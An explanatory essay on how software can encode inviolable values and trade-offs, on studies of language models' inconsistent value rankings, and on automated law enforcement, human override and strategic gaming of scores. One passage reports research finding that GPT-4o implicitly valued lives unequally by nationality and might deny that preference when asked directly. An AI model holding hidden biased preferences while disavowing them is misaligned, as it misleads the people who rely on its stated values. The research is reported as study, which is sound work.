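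Strict priority breaks only the fourth axiom, continuity. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the outcomes are a safe road that saves $1,000,000, a safe road that saves nothing, and a disturbed grave. Under strict priority, no such gamble exists. A gamble with any chance of disturbing a grave, however small, is worse than the safe road that saves nothing, and a gamble with no such chance is better.

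Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that when preferences satisfy the other axioms but not continuity, each option needs a list of numbers, compared in order from first to last. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that two numbers are enough if there is just one infinitely bad outcome and continuity holds among all the others. The first number is the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and the second is the expected ordinary benefit.

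The paper also covers systems that make many decisions in sequence. Under mild conditions, strict priority always allows a fixed plan that is best from every starting point and never chooses at random, but a limit on expected violations may not. Suppose the cap is 10 in a million, and a third route, C, saves $4,000,000 at a risk of 19 in a million. The cap rules out C on its own. But if the software tosses a coin between A and C, the overall risk is exactly 10 in a million and the expected saving is $2,000,000, twice what B offers. A system that obeys the cap on average should therefore toss the coin, and half the time it will build C, which the cap forbids.

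This breaks independence as well as continuity, because the software prefers A to C but also prefers an even chance of A or C to getting A for certain. A designer can prevent the software from choosing the coin toss by applying the cap to each route separately.

Someone who really holds a value above all others will reject the continuity axiom, and this is not necessarily a mistake. But most people accept tiny risks to things they call priceless, and strict priority cannot represent this. Shakerinava and colleagues limit strict priority to objectives that nobody can trade off, and they think such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

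One compromise is to treat nearly equal risks as ties. Suppose the software ignores differences below 0.15 in a million, and a route D has a risk of 1.2 in a million and saves $2,000,000. The software then ranks B above A and D above B, because each pair ties on risk and the higher-ranked route saves more. But it ranks A above D, because their risks differ by 0.2 in a million, so the ranking is circular. The designer can avoid this by comparing every route with the safest one available, which permits A and B and leads the software to choose B. The rule then works like a cap on risk that moves with the available routes. If A became unavailable, B would be the safest route and the software would choose D.

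### The price that a constraint implies

An economist might say that a cap still implies a price. Let r be the risk in parts per million, and suppose building closer to the burial ground saves 2r − 0.05r² million dollars. Without a cap, the planner would choose r = 20 and save $20 million. With a cap of 10, it chooses r = 10 and saves $15 million.

At the cap, allowing one more part per million of risk would save about $1 million. This rate is called the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. Scaled up to the certainty of disturbing a grave, it comes to about $1 trillion. When a planner maximises U(r) subject to r ≤ c and the cap binds, the multiplier is λ = U′(c), the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the cap loosens. If the cap were 25 parts per million, the planner would stop at 20 anyway, and the shadow price would be zero.

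A planner with no cap would also stop at r = 10 if it subtracted $1 million for every part per million of risk. The community may therefore seem to have valued a grave at $1 trillion, even if it says otherwise.

The two planners stop agreeing if land prices rise and every saving doubles. The planner with the penalty moves to r = 15, because the extra savings now outweigh the charge. The planner with the cap stays at r = 10, and its shadow price rises to $2 trillion, even though the community's view of the graves hasn't changed. The shadow price measures the cost of keeping the constraint, which depends on land and engineering, and the community may refuse any sum for breaking it.

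Shadow prices can still be useful to people who would never sell. If the cap at one burial ground implies a price of $1 trillion and the cap at another implies $1 billion, the planner could loosen the first slightly, tighten the second a lot, and reduce the total risk to graves without spending more. A planner who refuses to calculate the prices will miss this. But the first community would then bear more risk so that the second could bear less, and it may have agreed to its cap on the understanding that nobody would make such a trade.

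### Whose violations count, and how the software detects them

Whether a system may put one community's graves at more risk to protect another's depends on what the refusal is meant to achieve. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished the goal of minimising total rights violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", from a side-constraint that forbids a person to commit any herself.

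Suppose a river is washing away the edge of the burial ground and will destroy five graves. The planner can save them by building a wall whose foundations would destroy a sixth. If its objective is to minimise the number of destroyed graves, it builds the wall. If it has a constraint against destroying graves, it does not build the wall, and the river destroys all five.

Strict priority, as described above, is a goal of the first kind because it minimises the total risk to graves from any source. Shakerinava and colleagues compare it to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. A robot that must injure one person to save five will break that law whether or not it acts.

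Both versions are hard to accept in some cases. The minimising planner may destroy any grave to save enough others, so no family can be sure its own is safe. The constrained planner can end up with five destroyed graves when destroying one would have prevented that. Baron and Spranca's research suggests that many people understand protected values as rules about their own actions, which favours the constraint, but a designer would have to ask this community which version it meant. The constraint also requires the software to work out which violations are its own. If a contractor follows the planner's route and digs carelessly, someone has to decide in advance whether that counts as the planner's violation.

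Software also has to detect violations, which it can do only through measurement. The rule "never build on the burial ground" becomes "never cross this line on the map". The constraint is absolute, but it applies only to the map, so if a survey wrongly marks the cheapest route as clear of graves, a planner that minimises cost will choose that route every time. A wide margin around the line would help if the survey had put the boundary slightly in the wrong place, but not if it had missed a separate group of graves.

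Small probabilities are even harder to check. Someone relying on experience alone would have to observe about 300,000 similar decisions without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. Telling a risk of 1.0 in a million from one of 1.1 in a million would take hundreds of millions of decisions of each kind. A system that applies strict priority would give up $1,000,000 because of a difference that may be only an error in the estimate.

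### Options that are "on a par"

Each encoding can rank any two routes it permits, or declare a tie. In a draft paper, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that this is a mistake about values, because two options can also be on a par. Such options are very different but in the same general range of value. Each is better in some respects, but neither is better overall, and they are not equal.

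Her argument relies on small improvements to one option. Suppose a donor compares Oxfam with the Against Malaria Foundation and finds neither the better choice. If the two were equally good, an extra hundred mosquito nets should make the second better. Often it does not, so the charities were not equal. Yet the donor can still choose between them for good reasons, so they must be comparable in some way. A single score cannot represent this relation, because any increase to one of two equal scores puts that option ahead.

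Chang considers two other explanations of why such cases are hard. The first is that the donor lacks information. But a person who tastes two teas knows how both taste to her, and she may still find neither tastier, even after one is slightly improved. The second is that words such as "better" are vague. Chang replies that people may settle a vague question by picking a precise definition at random, but nobody should place a foster child by tossing a coin between definitions of the child's best interests. This reply is less convincing than the first, because the high stakes alone might make the coin toss wrong, even if "best interests" is vague. Chang accepts that she may be wrong about what makes these cases hard, and thinks that a machine able to recognise them would be useful either way.

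In her proposed design, the machine passes these cases to people. She imagines a hiring system that finds its top two candidates, Arun and Bing, on a par. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The hiring committee can commit to productivity as something the firm stands for. The machine then increases the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. Or the committee can "drift", choosing Arun for good reasons without that commitment. The machine then records the choice for this pair and doesn't change its weights.

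Chang insists that the committee must actually make the commitment. A machine that correctly predicted what the committee would commit to and changed its weights without asking would no longer have the committee's values. It would rank some later candidates that the committee would still find hard to choose between.

Parity fits tragic trade-offs, such as the choice between disturbing a burial ground and sending traffic past a school, better than it fits offers of money for something sacred. A community that would not sell its burial ground for any sum does not regard the ground and the money as on a par. In the tragic case, an optimiser could settle the choice with finite weights, which set an exchange rate between the two values, or with strict priority, which always ranks one above the other. Under Chang's proposal, the software would instead report that it has no answer and let people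 take responsibility for one.

This could be a heavy burden. If 1% of a million decisions were hard, people would have to settle 10,000 of them, and they might start approving whatever was cheapest. Parity can also lead people to a worse outcome through a series of reasonable choices. Suppose route F is on a par with both route E and a slightly improved version of E. A committee could reasonably switch from the improved E to F, and later from F to the original E, ending up with a worse road than it started with. A machine that recorded the committee's choices could warn it before the second switch.

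### Trade-offs made by language models

Developers train a language model on text and on people's judgements of its answers. The model has no setting for w and no list of permitted routes, so researchers have to infer from its choices what it would trade for what.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this by requiring models to choose between two outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and asked each question with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility score to each outcome, using a formula related to Bradley–Terry. These scores fitted the larger models' choices better. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1 per cent of the cases sampled from the largest models.

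Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between lives. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the scores for saving N lives there, then found how many lives in one country scored the same as a given number in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. They note that the same model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

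GPT-4o had to choose one option in every comparison, even if it valued the lives equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) therefore had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

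This is strong evidence that the question format helped produce the exchange rates, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not repeat the original calculation. Training may also have taught the model that "no preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about nationality. If a hospital used such a model to allocate a single ambulance, it would have to choose. The small leanings that appear under forced choice might then decide who gets help, though neither experiment tested this.

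Other models also often choose a neutral answer when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, each model chose one of these at least 48.2 per cent of the time, and some always did. A forced choice hides both answers, as it does with people who are torn or indifferent.

Trivial changes to a question can alter a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

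For a model to hold one moral principle above the others, it must at least rank them consistently. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on this, using seven principles that included physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Each question gave the model two short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. A full set contained all 21 pairings of the principles. Each model answered six sets of differing severity, with the descriptions in both orders, which made 60 sets across the five models. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of sampling answers repeatedly.

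In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Random choices would produce a consistent ranking in only about one set in 400. But a model should almost always favour a principle it treats as inviolable, and the model followed its ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

The rankings also often depended on the order of the descriptions. In 26 of 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which description came first, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the answers failed to form one. Grok ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong in one set, but second from last when the descriptions were swapped.

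Averaging hid most of these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the combined ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders before looking for circular preferences, which may be one reason they found so few.

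Wasson and colleagues ran every model without the step-by-step reasoning that many models can now do before answering. They also relied on human ratings of which principle each description violated and how severely, and the models may have understood the descriptions differently from the raters. In every set, the descriptions of physical harm were more severe than those of disloyalty, so any ranking of the principles may partly reflect the severity of the descriptions.

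Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models with and without reasoning. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers an outcome to an unrelated alternative, improving the outcome should not make the model less likely to choose it. The researchers compared every version of 100 outcomes with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

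When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. But across each series of seven increasingly good versions, the chance of choosing the outcome rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Parity would not explain the failures, because a series could pass even if an improvement made no difference. One small dip was enough to fail a series, however, and the general trend was usually upwards.

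With reasoning, the share of series without a fall rose from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent for its smallest version, but dropped from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent for GLM-4.5. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than the full one, both with and without reasoning.

The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion. With reasoning switched on, only 39 per cent of the series about personal freedom and 43 per cent of those about religion had no fall, compared with 89 per cent of those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from. The 100 outcomes covered 12 subjects, so some of these figures may depend on only a few outcomes. Still, much of what communities hold sacred is religious. A planner that relied on a language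 model's learned preferences to keep roads off burial grounds might protect one site and not another because of the question's wording.

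## Rules applied without exception: discretion, mercy and human override

A community may want software to enforce the rule protecting its sacred burial ground every time, but people expect most other rules to be applied with some leniency. An officer who stops someone for driving at 34 mph in a 30 mph zone can let them go with a warning, and legislators write many laws knowing that officials will sometimes be lenient. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) warns against enforcing such laws perfectly.

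### Fines set for rare detection

Suppose a town wants each speeding offence to cost a driver $1.50 on average. Police catch one offence in 100, so the town sets the fine at $150. The average cost of an offence is qF, where q is the chance that police detect it and F is the fine. A commuter who speeds 200 times a year pays about $300 in fines. If cameras then catch her every time, q rises from 0.01 to 1, and the same driving costs her $30,000 a year.

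Most drivers would slow down long before they had paid that much, but they would be responding to a penalty a hundred times heavier than the one the town chose. The town could correct this by cutting the fine to $1.50, which might be fairer than the old arrangement. According to a National Academies discussion of speed enforcement, severe penalties can have unwanted side effects when people think officials are punishing a random few among many offenders. A small fine for every offender avoids that complaint. Complete enforcement can therefore be proportionate if someone lowers the penalties when the cameras go up, though a government that wants the revenue has a reason not to lower them.

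A lower fine does not bring back warnings or mercy. Many criminal laws excuse a person who broke the rule to prevent a greater harm, such as a driver rushing someone to hospital. She can explain this to an officer at the roadside, but a camera records only her speed. Designers can code in some leniency. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and a speed camera could send a warning for the first offence each year. But designers have to foresee each situation that deserves leniency, and drivers meet situations that nobody foresaw, such as a fallen tree or a construction sign that a repair crew forgot to take down.

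Coded leniency is also easier to exploit than an officer's. If drivers learn that the software ignores anything up to 5 mph over the limit, the limit is in effect 5 mph higher, whereas they can't be sure how much an officer will tolerate. Hartzog and colleagues consider this uncertainty a benefit. They propose that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep human involvement and delay in another. If cameras detect offences, for example, a person should decide which ones to punish.

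They accept, among the benefits of automation, that better detection may deter crime and that a program that treats identical inputs identically cannot let a driver off because an officer likes her. Few people would want police to overlook assaults for the sake of flexibility. They also argue, more ambitiously, that a society needs room to break laws, because campaigners such as Martin Luther King and Gandhi changed unjust laws partly by disobeying them. That is a good reason to fear complete enforcement of laws on protest, but it has little bearing on speed limits.

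### One speed limit, 52 programs

Hartzog, Conti and their colleagues Lisa Shay and John Nelson at the US Military Academy had already tested how much discretion goes into coding a simple law. Their experiment, "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", used speeding because it seemed the easiest case. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that speeding is a strict liability offence, so a court doesn't need to know what the driver intended. A program should therefore only have to compare the car's speed with the limit.

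Four academics recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius from its on-board computer during an hour-long commute and built a realistic set of speed limits to match. They gave both to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. The academics told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave some of the programmers a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

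Every program used the same data, but the number of tickets varied widely. According to Hartzog and colleagues, a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets for the one-hour trip. Police stationed at most two cars along that route on any day, and often none.

To see how programs can differ so much, suppose a car's computer records its speed once a second. On one trip, the driver speeds for a total of 600 seconds across 12 separate stretches, exceeding the limit by more than 10 mph in two of them.

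| What the program counts as one offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 600 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 12 |
| Each stretch that goes more than 10 mph over | 2 |
| The whole trip | 1 |

A statute that only sets a 30 mph limit does not specify how to count violations from repeated speed readings. An officer with a speed gun never had to decide, because she took one reading and wrote one ticket. Programmers automating enforcement for a study did, and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported that they also had to decide whether to punish every violation or tolerate minor ones. When the researchers later asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, nearly all said no, and one said yes on condition that she could build in a secret exception for herself.

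These were students working on a single commute, and a transport department would test its software before fining anyone. The researchers recommend a careful specification and rigorous testing to reduce the variation. Someone would still have to make the choices in the table, but a specification would let a person with legal authority make them in public, rather than leaving a programmer to guess.

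### Where discretion goes when a rule removes it

American sentencing law had tried to remove discretion decades earlier, without software. From the 1970s, legislatures set more mandatory minimum sentences to make punishment fairer and more predictable. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, by Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, recounts that judges lost the power to adjust a sentence, but prosecutors could still choose the charge, and with it the minimum. Some used the threat of a long mandatory sentence to obtain easy guilty pleas. Judges sentence in open court, but prosecutors make these decisions out of public view and rarely have to account for them.

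Where murder carried an automatic death sentence, many juries avoided imposing it by refusing to convict people they believed were guilty. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences, ruling that a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. In 2012 it struck down mandatory life imprisonment without parole for juveniles for similar reasons.

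Software can move discretion to programmers who do not know they are exercising it. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefits systems into which programmers had put incorrect rules, more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose. A claimant could ask even a harsh caseworker which rule she was applying, but these systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation, and many kept no record that anyone could use to trace the reason.

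Rules may also constrain human officials less than lawyers assume. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a realistic car accident case. They randomly varied what the law said, whether it was a precise rule or a looser standard, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that a rule constrained judges more than a standard, and no evidence that sympathy mattered. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Still, it suggests that replacing a judge with a program changes more than replacing a standard with a rule, and it does not support the idea that judges with discretion will favour the party they feel sorry for.

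### What the right to be an exception requires

Cen and Raghavan take individual sentencing as a model for decisions based on data. They propose a right that would stop the landlord from presuming that her rule fits an applicant. This right rests on three considerations: individualisation, uncertainty and harm.

A rule is more individualised if it uses more of the relevant information about someone, as when a lending model uses occupation as well as age and address. But finer descriptions leave fewer past cases to learn from. Suppose a landlord finds that 1,200 of 10,000 past tenants with old convictions left rent unpaid, which is 12 per cent. She then narrows the group to the 25 who share the applicant's age, job and rental history, and finds that 3 of them left rent unpaid. That is also 12 per cent, and it describes the applicant better, but it is much less certain. The 95 per cent confidence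 interval runs from about 3 to 31 per cent, compared with 11.4 to 12.6 per cent for the larger group.

More data could shrink that interval. Cen and Raghavan call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much anyone knows at the time. The landlord could be sure that 12 per cent of such people leave rent unpaid and still not know whether this person will, since that may depend on later events, such as losing her job or making a new friend. A college that predicts an applicant's grades from those of earlier students likewise holds her responsible for how other people performed.

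The more harm a decision can do, the less uncertainty is acceptable. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life because of a prediction that she will commit murder. Even if the prediction used every fact available about the newborn, most people would say that too much is unknown to justify confining her. For decisions that do little harm, a cursory check may be enough. Cen and Raghavan offer no scale for measuring harm and refer instead to existing laws, such as the European Union's data protection rules on decisions with "significant effects".

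They also outline how someone could enforce the right. Before using a rule, the institution would have to assess the possible harm and show that the rule is individualised enough and either accounts for uncertainty or reports it to the human decision-maker. A person could later challenge the decision on any of these points. The institution could reply that doing better would take significant resources or cause disproportionate harm to others. The person could then win by proposing an alternative that would do neither.

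### Why higher accuracy is a different demand

Accuracy is an average over many people. If a court's model improves from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, it makes half as many mistakes, but nobody has considered whether it is wrong about the next defendant. Large institutions can also repeat the same mistake. Human employers misjudge people in different ways, so one may hire someone whom another overlooks. If every employer buys the same hiring software, one misjudgement can lead them all to reject the same person.

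A decision can violate a person's right to be an exception even when the prediction behind it is correct. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a court that decides sentences by tossing a coin. The coin will be right about some defendants, but no court should use it on anyone. A court can also respect the right and still make a mistake. The distinction matters because mistakes are often impossible to prove. A defendant jailed before trial cannot show that he would have come back to court, but he can show that the judge relied on a crude score without asking how it applied to him.

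Eric Loomis made a similar argument in Wisconsin. He pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting itself. The judge consulted a commercial risk score, COMPAS, before sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, and Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individual sentence. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, partly because he could have "denied or explained" the information that went into the report. Cen and Raghavan object that this left him to prove that a formula he could not see did not fit him. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, point out that the score may not have changed his sentence. If so, it did not harm him, but they think the court still wronged him by denying him the understanding he needed to make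 his case.

Rubel and colleagues also show that an accurate measure can still be a poor basis for judging someone. In 2010 Washington, D.C., dismissed teachers with roughly the lowest 2 per cent of scores on an evaluation system called IMPACT, and roughly the lowest 5 per cent the following year. Much of a score came from an estimate of how far the teacher had raised her pupils' test results. The American Statistical Association has warned that most studies attribute only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers. Better statistics might solve this problem. But suppose a perfectly reliable test shows that two classes learned little, one because the teacher set the wrong work and the other because the room had no air conditioning. Only the first teacher is responsible for the result, and Rubel and colleagues argue that the second could not reasonably endorse a system that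 dismissed her for it.

The landlord could write part of the right into her formula. She gains G from a tenant who pays and loses L on one who does not. If she also counts the harm H that a refusal does to the applicant, she should accept anyone whose risk p is below (G + H)/(G + L). With G = 1, L = 9 and H = 0.5, the cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and she accepts the applicant with a 12 per cent risk. But no one has looked at that applicant individually. Aleatoric uncertainty affects everyone with the same score alike, so it supports a more lenient rule for all of them but cannot identify the exceptions. The landlord would need evidence that the model does not use, such as a reference from a previous landlord, to find those. Somebody has to read that evidence, which is why most proposals for protecting exceptions rely on a person who can overrule the software.

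### How judges compare with a prediction

Courts provide the best evidence on how well people use that power, because American judges make many bail decisions and courts record who returns. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would miss court if released. It could learn only from defendants whom judges had released. But courts there assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it was jailing as many people as a strict judge, then compared its results with the strict judge's.

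One simulation using New York data replaced judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial with an algorithm's ranking. This reduced crime, which in the data meant mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Alternatively, the algorithm could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Courts usually show judges a score and let them decide, which may produce a much smaller gain or none.

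*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10 per cent made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events.

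A court could respond by letting only the successful judges override. That would improve its predictions, but it would select judges for skill at predicting, and a merciful judge may see the risk clearly and still accept it.

### Mistakes and mercy in the same data

Suppose a judge weighs the harm a defendant might do if released against the harm that jail would do to him. She puts the harm of a missed court date at 10. A 19-year-old has a 30 per cent risk of missing court, so the expected harm of releasing him is 3. A 45-year-old has a 20 per cent risk, so the expected harm is 2. She thinks jail would do the teenager a harm of 4 and the older man a harm of 1.5, so she releases the teenager and jails the older man. An algorithm that ranks people by risk alone would do the opposite, and a study that measured only missed court dates would record her choice as an error.

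Another judge might make the same two decisions because she wrongly believes that teenagers always turn up. Her choice is a mistake by her own standards, and an accurate score would help her. The two judges' records look identical, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Showing judges the risk of reoffending is one way to test whether they are lenient because they underestimate it or for some other reason. Virginia did something close to this when it introduced risk scores for felony sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. A large part of the explanation was that judges kept treating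 young people leniently, even though their greater likelihood of reoffending gave them high scores. Courts have long regarded the young as less blameworthy, and these judges apparently still did so after seeing the scores.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict badly. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They checked whether judges might be trying to prevent violent crime in particular or to limit racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could do better on those aims too. They could not check for aims that their data did not capture, such as sparing a defendant's children. The objection is also stronger in sentencing, where judges may properly consider blame, than in bail, where the law gives them a narrower task and a judge who overrides at random is probably making mistakes.

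An override can be a value judgement and still be a bad one. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, with release without a money bond as the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that they were more likely to do so for black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores, so black defendants benefited less from the lenient default. The score may also be biased, but that would not explain why judges treated people with similar scores differently.

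Judges in Virginia used their discretion to treat young defendants more leniently, while judges in Kentucky used it to treat black defendants more harshly. A court that abolished overrides would end both effects. It could instead publish how often each judge overrides and for whom, and require judges to give reasons specific enough to compare. Consistent leniency towards teenagers could then become an open policy that voters might support or reject, but it is harder to imagine a preference based on race becoming one.

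### Whose values an override serves

In most offices, the person who can overrule the software did not choose its purpose. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses employment services that use a score to recommend training for job seekers. A policy-maker chooses the algorithm to serve a social aim, and caseworkers make the final decisions. If caseworkers can change any recommendation, the policy-maker has no control over which values the service follows. Limiting how many recommendations they can change helps less than it might seem to.

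Suppose a housing charity's trustees decide that old convictions should no longer count against applicants. The charity's software handles 1,000 applications a year and recommends flats for 50 people with such convictions. Caseworkers may overrule 5 per cent of all recommendations, or 50 a year, so those who distrust people with convictions could refuse all 50 and stay within the limit. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues also found that a reviewer with a limited number of changes could have a significant effect on the outcome.

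They recommend telling reviewers what the system is meant to achieve and defining their role clearly. A caseworker who sees only a risk score may think her job is to catch risky applicants the software has missed. The policy-maker could also choose the algorithm that gives the best result if reviewers use their powers as badly as the rules allow. For the charity, that might mean letting caseworkers overturn refusals but not offers. This would preserve the trustees' leniency, but a caseworker who found a good reason to refuse someone could not act on it.

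Reviewers can also fail by accepting the system's decisions too readily. Hartzog and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Danielle Citron on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect it is wrong. Time pressure probably makes this worse. If cameras produce 100,000 notices a month, a city needs about 21 full-time staff to spend two minutes on each. That is enough time to check a number plate, but not to find out whether the driver was on her way to hospital.

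The usual answer is to let people appeal. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the speeding experiment, the law professor Harry Surden said that appealing against an automated decision should be as easy as issuing one, Robohub reported. He was responding to a complaint about software that removes lawful videos from YouTube. At present, a machine can send a notice with almost no effort, while the recipient may spend hours getting through to a person. Appeals also help only those who make them, and few people may do so. Few applied when Michigan required people to apply to have their convictions cleared.

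## How being scored changes behaviour and values

Someone who expects a bad score can try to improve it beforehand instead of appealing afterwards. Suppose a tenant-screening company gives points for time spent at one address. A tenant might stay in a damp flat for another year, which raises her score without making her any more reliable. Landlords might refuse a man with a low score, so he moves into short lets far from his job, loses the job and falls behind on the rent, as the score predicted. A woman who used to pay her bills because she disliked owing people money might begin to care about the score for its own sake. Scoring can change the measurements, the outcome or what people want, and evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others.

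### Changing what a system measures

Children tend to do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected pupils on this basis, some parents would soon buy books just to get their children admitted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game with two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change her data, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and rejection −1, so she will change her data if that gets her accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury tries to classify people correctly according to their original data.

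Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 on this scale. A family will buy up to 49 more to get in. If the school admits anyone with at least 101, every family that started with 52 or more gets in. If it raises the cut-off to 150, only families that started with more than 100 will buy the rest, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. Hardt and colleagues proved that when costs have this simple form, the Jury can do no better than set a cut-off, and gave a fast method of finding a nearly optimal one from examples.

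The higher cut-off restores accuracy at the families' expense. The school always wanted families with 120 books, but such a family now has to buy 30 more that nobody will read. The Jury's payoff does not include that waste. Costs may also differ between families. If each book costs a poorer family 0.1, it will buy at most 19, so it needs 131 books of its own to reach the cut-off. A rule that corrects for gaming by the average family can therefore reject poorer children whom the school wanted.

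The researchers also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer loses income by removing a link but can easily add words. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and these assumptions were somewhat wrong. The researchers simulated the gaming, so the test does not show how actual spammers would respond. When the losses and effort involved in gaming follow a more complicated pattern, a nearly optimal rule can be too hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a rule that is better than its close neighbours.

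Institutions often say they keep their scoring formulas secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues argue that formulas leak and that outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Secrecy also harms people who never tried to game anything, such as Eric Loomis, who could not examine the formula behind the risk score that a judge consulted before sentencing him.

Some data are nearly impossible to game. A tenant can stay longer at an address or ask a friend for a reference, but she cannot change the fact that a court convicted her in 2012. A designer who wants a score that people cannot manipulate therefore has a reason to rely on old convictions and distrust recent evidence of change, although giving people second chances requires the opposite.

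### How the owner of a score comes to police conduct

Recent evidence is still useful if some people can produce it more easily than others. Slee (2019) explains this in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* using the economics of signalling. If capable people find it easier to earn a degree, only they will think it worth the effort, and employers can rely on degrees without policing anyone. If everyone finds it equally easy, degrees no longer distinguish between applicants, even though they are all genuine. The same applies to a course that a landlord accepts as proof of rehabilitation. A year of weekly attendance might separate people who have changed from people who have not, while an online certificate that takes an afternoon probably would not.

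Slee thinks that most systems for sorting people lack this helpful property. People have a strong incentive to alter their data when doing so takes little effort or money, when the score is sensitive to the change and when the result matters to them. A pilot may not reveal the problem, because little depends on the score until an institution uses it widely. The score's owner then needs rules about how people may respond to it, which Slee calls "guardrails", to keep it accurate. Someone has to write these rules, judge doubtful cases and punish violations, so a company that set out to make predictions ends up regulating how people behave.

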